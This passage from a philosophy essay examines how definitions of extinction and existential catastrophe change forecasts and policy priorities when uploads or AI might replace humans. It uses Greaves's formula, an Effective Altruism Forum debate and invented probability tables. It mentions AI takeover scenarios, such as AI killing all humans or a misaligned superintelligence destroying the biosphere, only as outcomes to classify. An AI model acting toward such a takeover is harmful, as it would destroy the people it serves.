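Here V is the expected value of the future given our evidence, V(C) is what it would be if C happened, and V(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The number α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%.

V(C) has to measure what C would cause, not what C would be evidence of. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. People lose hope when they discover this, but the discovery is not the catastrophe. Likewise, if machines had replaced nearly everyone and the last few humans then found out that the machines felt nothing, the catastrophe would have been the replacement, not the discovery.

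However, the definition based on expected value can lead to a strange conclusion in that case. Suppose the evidence had strongly suggested that the machines were conscious and happy. Replacing people with them would not have lowered the expected value of the future, so by this definition it was not an existential catastrophe at the time, even though it ended nearly all human experience. The definition based on actual value gives the more natural answer, that it was one. A forecaster who prefers expected value can avoid this problem by describing the event as "replacement by machines that feel nothing", which would lower expected value whatever the evidence about these particular machines.

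Greaves argues that "potential", the word Bostrom and Ord use, should mean expected value. If it meant the best future still possible, almost nothing could destroy it. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown is surely a catastrophe, even though the best future is still possible. Much the same is true of a civilisation of unconscious machines with a 1% chance of creating conscious life.

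Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. So if machines revived *Homo sapiens* from stored genomes a century after the last person died, and the new people founded a flourishing society, the gap would not necessarily have been an existential catastrophe.

Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed the term *existential eucatastrophe* for the opposite of an existential catastrophe: an event that increases expected value by at least about as much as the future of humanity is already worth. If Shiller is right about how good artificial lives could be, replacing humanity might qualify. Replacing humanity by force, which Shiller rejects, might also qualify, even if it involved mass murder, because the definition depends only on the result.

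### What the benchmark leaves out

The formula compares every event with the immediate extinction of humanity, so it works only if we know how much value that extinction would destroy. That depends on what would come next. In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022), 93 forecasters put the chance at 40%. This is weak evidence, because no forecaster would be alive to check the prediction. But the possibility of another civilization is enough to affect the benchmark.

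Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 units, α is 50%, and nothing of value would follow if humanity died out. Extinction would reduce expected value by 100 units, so an event must reduce it by more than 50 to be an existential catastrophe. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that an equally good civilisation would evolve after us. Extinction would reduce expected value by only 60 units, and the threshold would fall to 30. A dictatorship that reduced it by 40 units would now be an existential catastrophe, only because another species might have done well if we had died out.

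If AI systems would carry on 95% as well without us, extinction would reduce the value of the future by 5%, and any event that reduced it by more than half that amount would count as an existential catastrophe. If they would do better than us, the formula's threshold would be negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count.

Greaves acknowledges that her benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and that people who reject this need a different benchmark. She also uses "humanity" for all Earth-originating intelligent sentient life, so by her definition immediate extinction would include the end of any conscious AI that already existed. Another species could still evolve later, or an unconscious AI could go on to create happy beings.

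The simplest repair is to stipulate that nothing follows the imagined extinction, neither a new species nor any kind of machine. The threshold would then stay the same however promising our possible successors were. The definition would no longer make the end of humanity an existential catastrophe automatically, but only if what actually followed was much worse. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to measure value. People who think the end of humanity would be a catastrophe whatever came next, as Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity might lead them to, would have to say so directly instead of relying on the formula.

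### A footnote on the Effective Altruism Forum

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a week-long debate. Users voted on whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of "our" extinction or to increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because digital minds might account for most of the value of the future. An edit to the announcement post, *Announcing*, clarified that it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed all humans and then lived good lives.

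*Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) collected the votes and comments. William Kiely objected that the footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, because an AI could take over and kill every human without causing extinction if the AI survived. He ignored the footnote when he voted, so he was answering a different question from people who followed it.

Toby Tremlett replied that a world with morally valuable digital minds should count as survival, and a world taken over by AI that was not conscious or morally valuable as extinction. Cotton-Barratt disliked this solution because people who disagree about what is valuable might never agree about what counts as extinction, even if they agreed about everything that had happened. He also asked how to classify an AI system in which one small component had a little moral value.

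Cotton-Barratt was right that the reply turned a question about who exists into a question about what matters. Greaves's word "sentient" is somewhat better, since whether a machine feels anything is at least partly a question of fact. But nobody can yet test for it reliably, and Cotton-Barratt's example of the small component is a problem for "sentient" too. He suggested dropping the definition and instead comparing work to ensure that there is any future at all, or that humans control it, with work to improve the futures that humans or AIs might control.

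The same confusion affected people's estimates. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which a user called finm put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because finm counted surviving AI as intelligent life. The philosopher William MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for an event after which intelligence would never return to Earth. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gave about 90% unless governments enforced a moratorium. He expected a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere, and doubted that such an AI would count as life or matter morally.

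These estimates are poor evidence of how much the three disagree about what will happen. If Colbourn counted a surviving AI as intelligent life, most of his 90% could disappear without any change in what he expected to happen. MacAskill's answer also depends on whether intelligence would evolve again. In the same discussion, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought a technological culture like ours probably would not evolve again. If so, an engineered pandemic that killed only humans would be much more final.

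### One forecast with four answers

An invented forecast shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible outcomes for the next few centuries as follows.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans continue | 80% |
| All humans become uploads | 6% |
| Conscious AI replaces humans | 5% |
| AI without consciousness replaces humans | 5% |
| Nothing intelligent is left | 4% |

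Her estimate of extinction risk depends on who has to survive.

| Who has to survive | Outcomes that count as extinction | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Uploads, either kind of AI, nothing left | 20% |
| Humans, including uploads | Either kind of AI, nothing left | 14% |
| Any intelligent, sentient successor | AI without consciousness, nothing left | 9% |
| Any intelligent successor | Nothing left | 4% |

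The highest figure is five times the lowest, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same throughout. The 9% figure also depends on uploads being conscious. If she gave that only a 50% chance, half of the 6% would count as extinction and the risk would be 12%.

Two people can also report the same risk while expecting very different futures. Someone who thinks humans have a 91% chance of continuing, and that otherwise nothing will be left, will report a 9% risk under all four rules. If she and the first forecaster both used the rule about sentient successors, they would seem to agree.

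Published estimates have mixed the extinction of the human species with existential catastrophe. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of total existential risk this century were typically 10% to 20%. In a note, he supported this with two sources. An informal poll gave a median 19% chance that the human species would go extinct by 2100, and the Stern Review on climate change assumed an extinction rate of 0.1% a year, which amounts to about 9.5% over a century. But by Bostrom's own definition, the extinction of the species and an existential catastrophe can each happen without the other, so the poll's figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of existential risk.

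Forecasting questions differ in the same way. The Metaculus question by jzima, with its forecast of 1%, counts universal uploading as extinction. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* asks what probability later experts will think people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The figure there was 38%. This question counts non-biological successors as humanity if biological humans *voluntarily* turned into them. The two figures also differ for several other reasons, including the dates and the inclusion of fates worse than extinction, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of the definitions.

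The consent condition would change the invented forecast again. If a third of the upload outcome involved compulsory scanning, two of its six percentage points would count as extinction, raising the risk from 14% to 16%.

### Choosing between policies

The definition can also determine which policy looks best. Suppose a government can fund only one of four programmes. The first would prevent mass uploading, moving its 6% to "humans continue". The second would halve the chance that either kind of AI replaces us. The third would develop reliable tests for consciousness, moving four of the five percentage points for unconscious AI to conscious AI. The fourth would build shelters against pandemics and other disasters, halving the chance that nothing is left. In the second and fourth programmes, the points removed go to "humans continue".

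| Programme | Only *Homo sapiens* counts | Uploads also count | Any sentient, intelligent successor counts | Any intelligent successor counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| Prevent mass uploading | **14%** | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| Halve replacement by AI | 15% | **9%** | 6.5% | 4% |
| Test AI for consciousness | 20% | 14% | **5%** | 4% |
| Build shelters | 18% | 12% | 7% | **2%** |

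Each definition leads to different priorities. Under the broadest one, preventing AI from replacing humanity does not reduce existential risk, because the AI is itself an intelligent successor. People who use that definition could therefore neglect the outcome that worries most of the public. Someone who counts only *Homo sapiens* could instead spend the whole budget on preventing people from uploading themselves, including people who want to and would be happy afterwards.

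Definitions also affect how much seems to be at stake. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, but at least 10^54 subjective years of life if most minds were emulations. If emulations cannot feel anything, the larger figure is too high by a factor of at least 10^20, unless biological life could far exceed his lower bound. An argument that reducing existential risk outweighs every other cause may therefore depend heavily on an unstated view about consciousness.

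Bostrom has a partial answer for people who are unsure what is valuable. He argues that we have reason to avoid an outcome if we are sure it would not be good, even if we don't know whether it would be bad. He also recommends keeping options open so that wiser people can decide later. This supports delaying an irreversible replacement, but it helps less with judging successors, because conscious heirs might be very good and unconscious ones nearly worthless, and someone still has to estimate how likely each is.

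### One definition or several outcomes

A single broad definition is useful because it stops people from ignoring a permanent dictatorship just because nobody went extinct, and it gives them one quantity to reduce. Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Following that rule requires first deciding which outcomes are acceptable.

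The single figure has the disadvantage of combining a forecast with a value judgement. A reader who sees "9%" can't tell whether the forecaster expects few AI takeovers or expects many and approves of them. If scientists later learned that uploads were not conscious, the forecaster would need a record of how she reached her figure to correct it.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human influence separately, but they did not design their classification for successors. They assume that biological extinction would also end humanity's prospects, and acknowledge that anyone who counts successors as preserving those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. In the uploads case, the species is extinct, but civilisation and human influence may both have survived, depending on whether the emulations' civilisation and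 influence count as human.

They also warn against multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each loss, since the losses may not be independent. In the invented forecast, suppose that humans who continue keep both their civilisation and their influence, that uploads count as human for this purpose, and that any intelligent successor can sustain civilisation. The chance of avoiding biological extinction is 80%, of keeping civilisation 96%, and of keeping human influence 86%. Multiplying these gives about 66%, which implies a 34% risk of losing at least one. The correct figure is 20%, because every outcome that ends civilisation or human influence also involves biological extinction.

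Separate reporting also has a practical weakness, because the rows for conscious and unconscious AI might never be resolved. A forecasting site can check whether any biological humans are alive, but it cannot yet check whether the machines that replaced them are conscious. A forecaster could instead give one probability that AI replaces humanity and another that such an AI would be conscious. In the invented forecast, those figures would be 10% and 50%.

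It seems best to report the outcomes separately and add them up under a stated rule when a decision requires a single figure. Greaves suggests something similar for scientific discussion, in which researchers could use an evaluative concept to choose which events to study but analyse each event in more neutral terms. Reporting outcomes separately takes little extra work. Finneron-Burns and Bostrom could both use the five rows without asking the forecaster what she meant by "humanity". Finneron-Burns could put the risk of humanity's end at 20% or more, depending on how well the surviving humans were living. Bostrom could count 4% as extinction and 5% as flawed realisation, and add any risk that the remaining worlds went badly.
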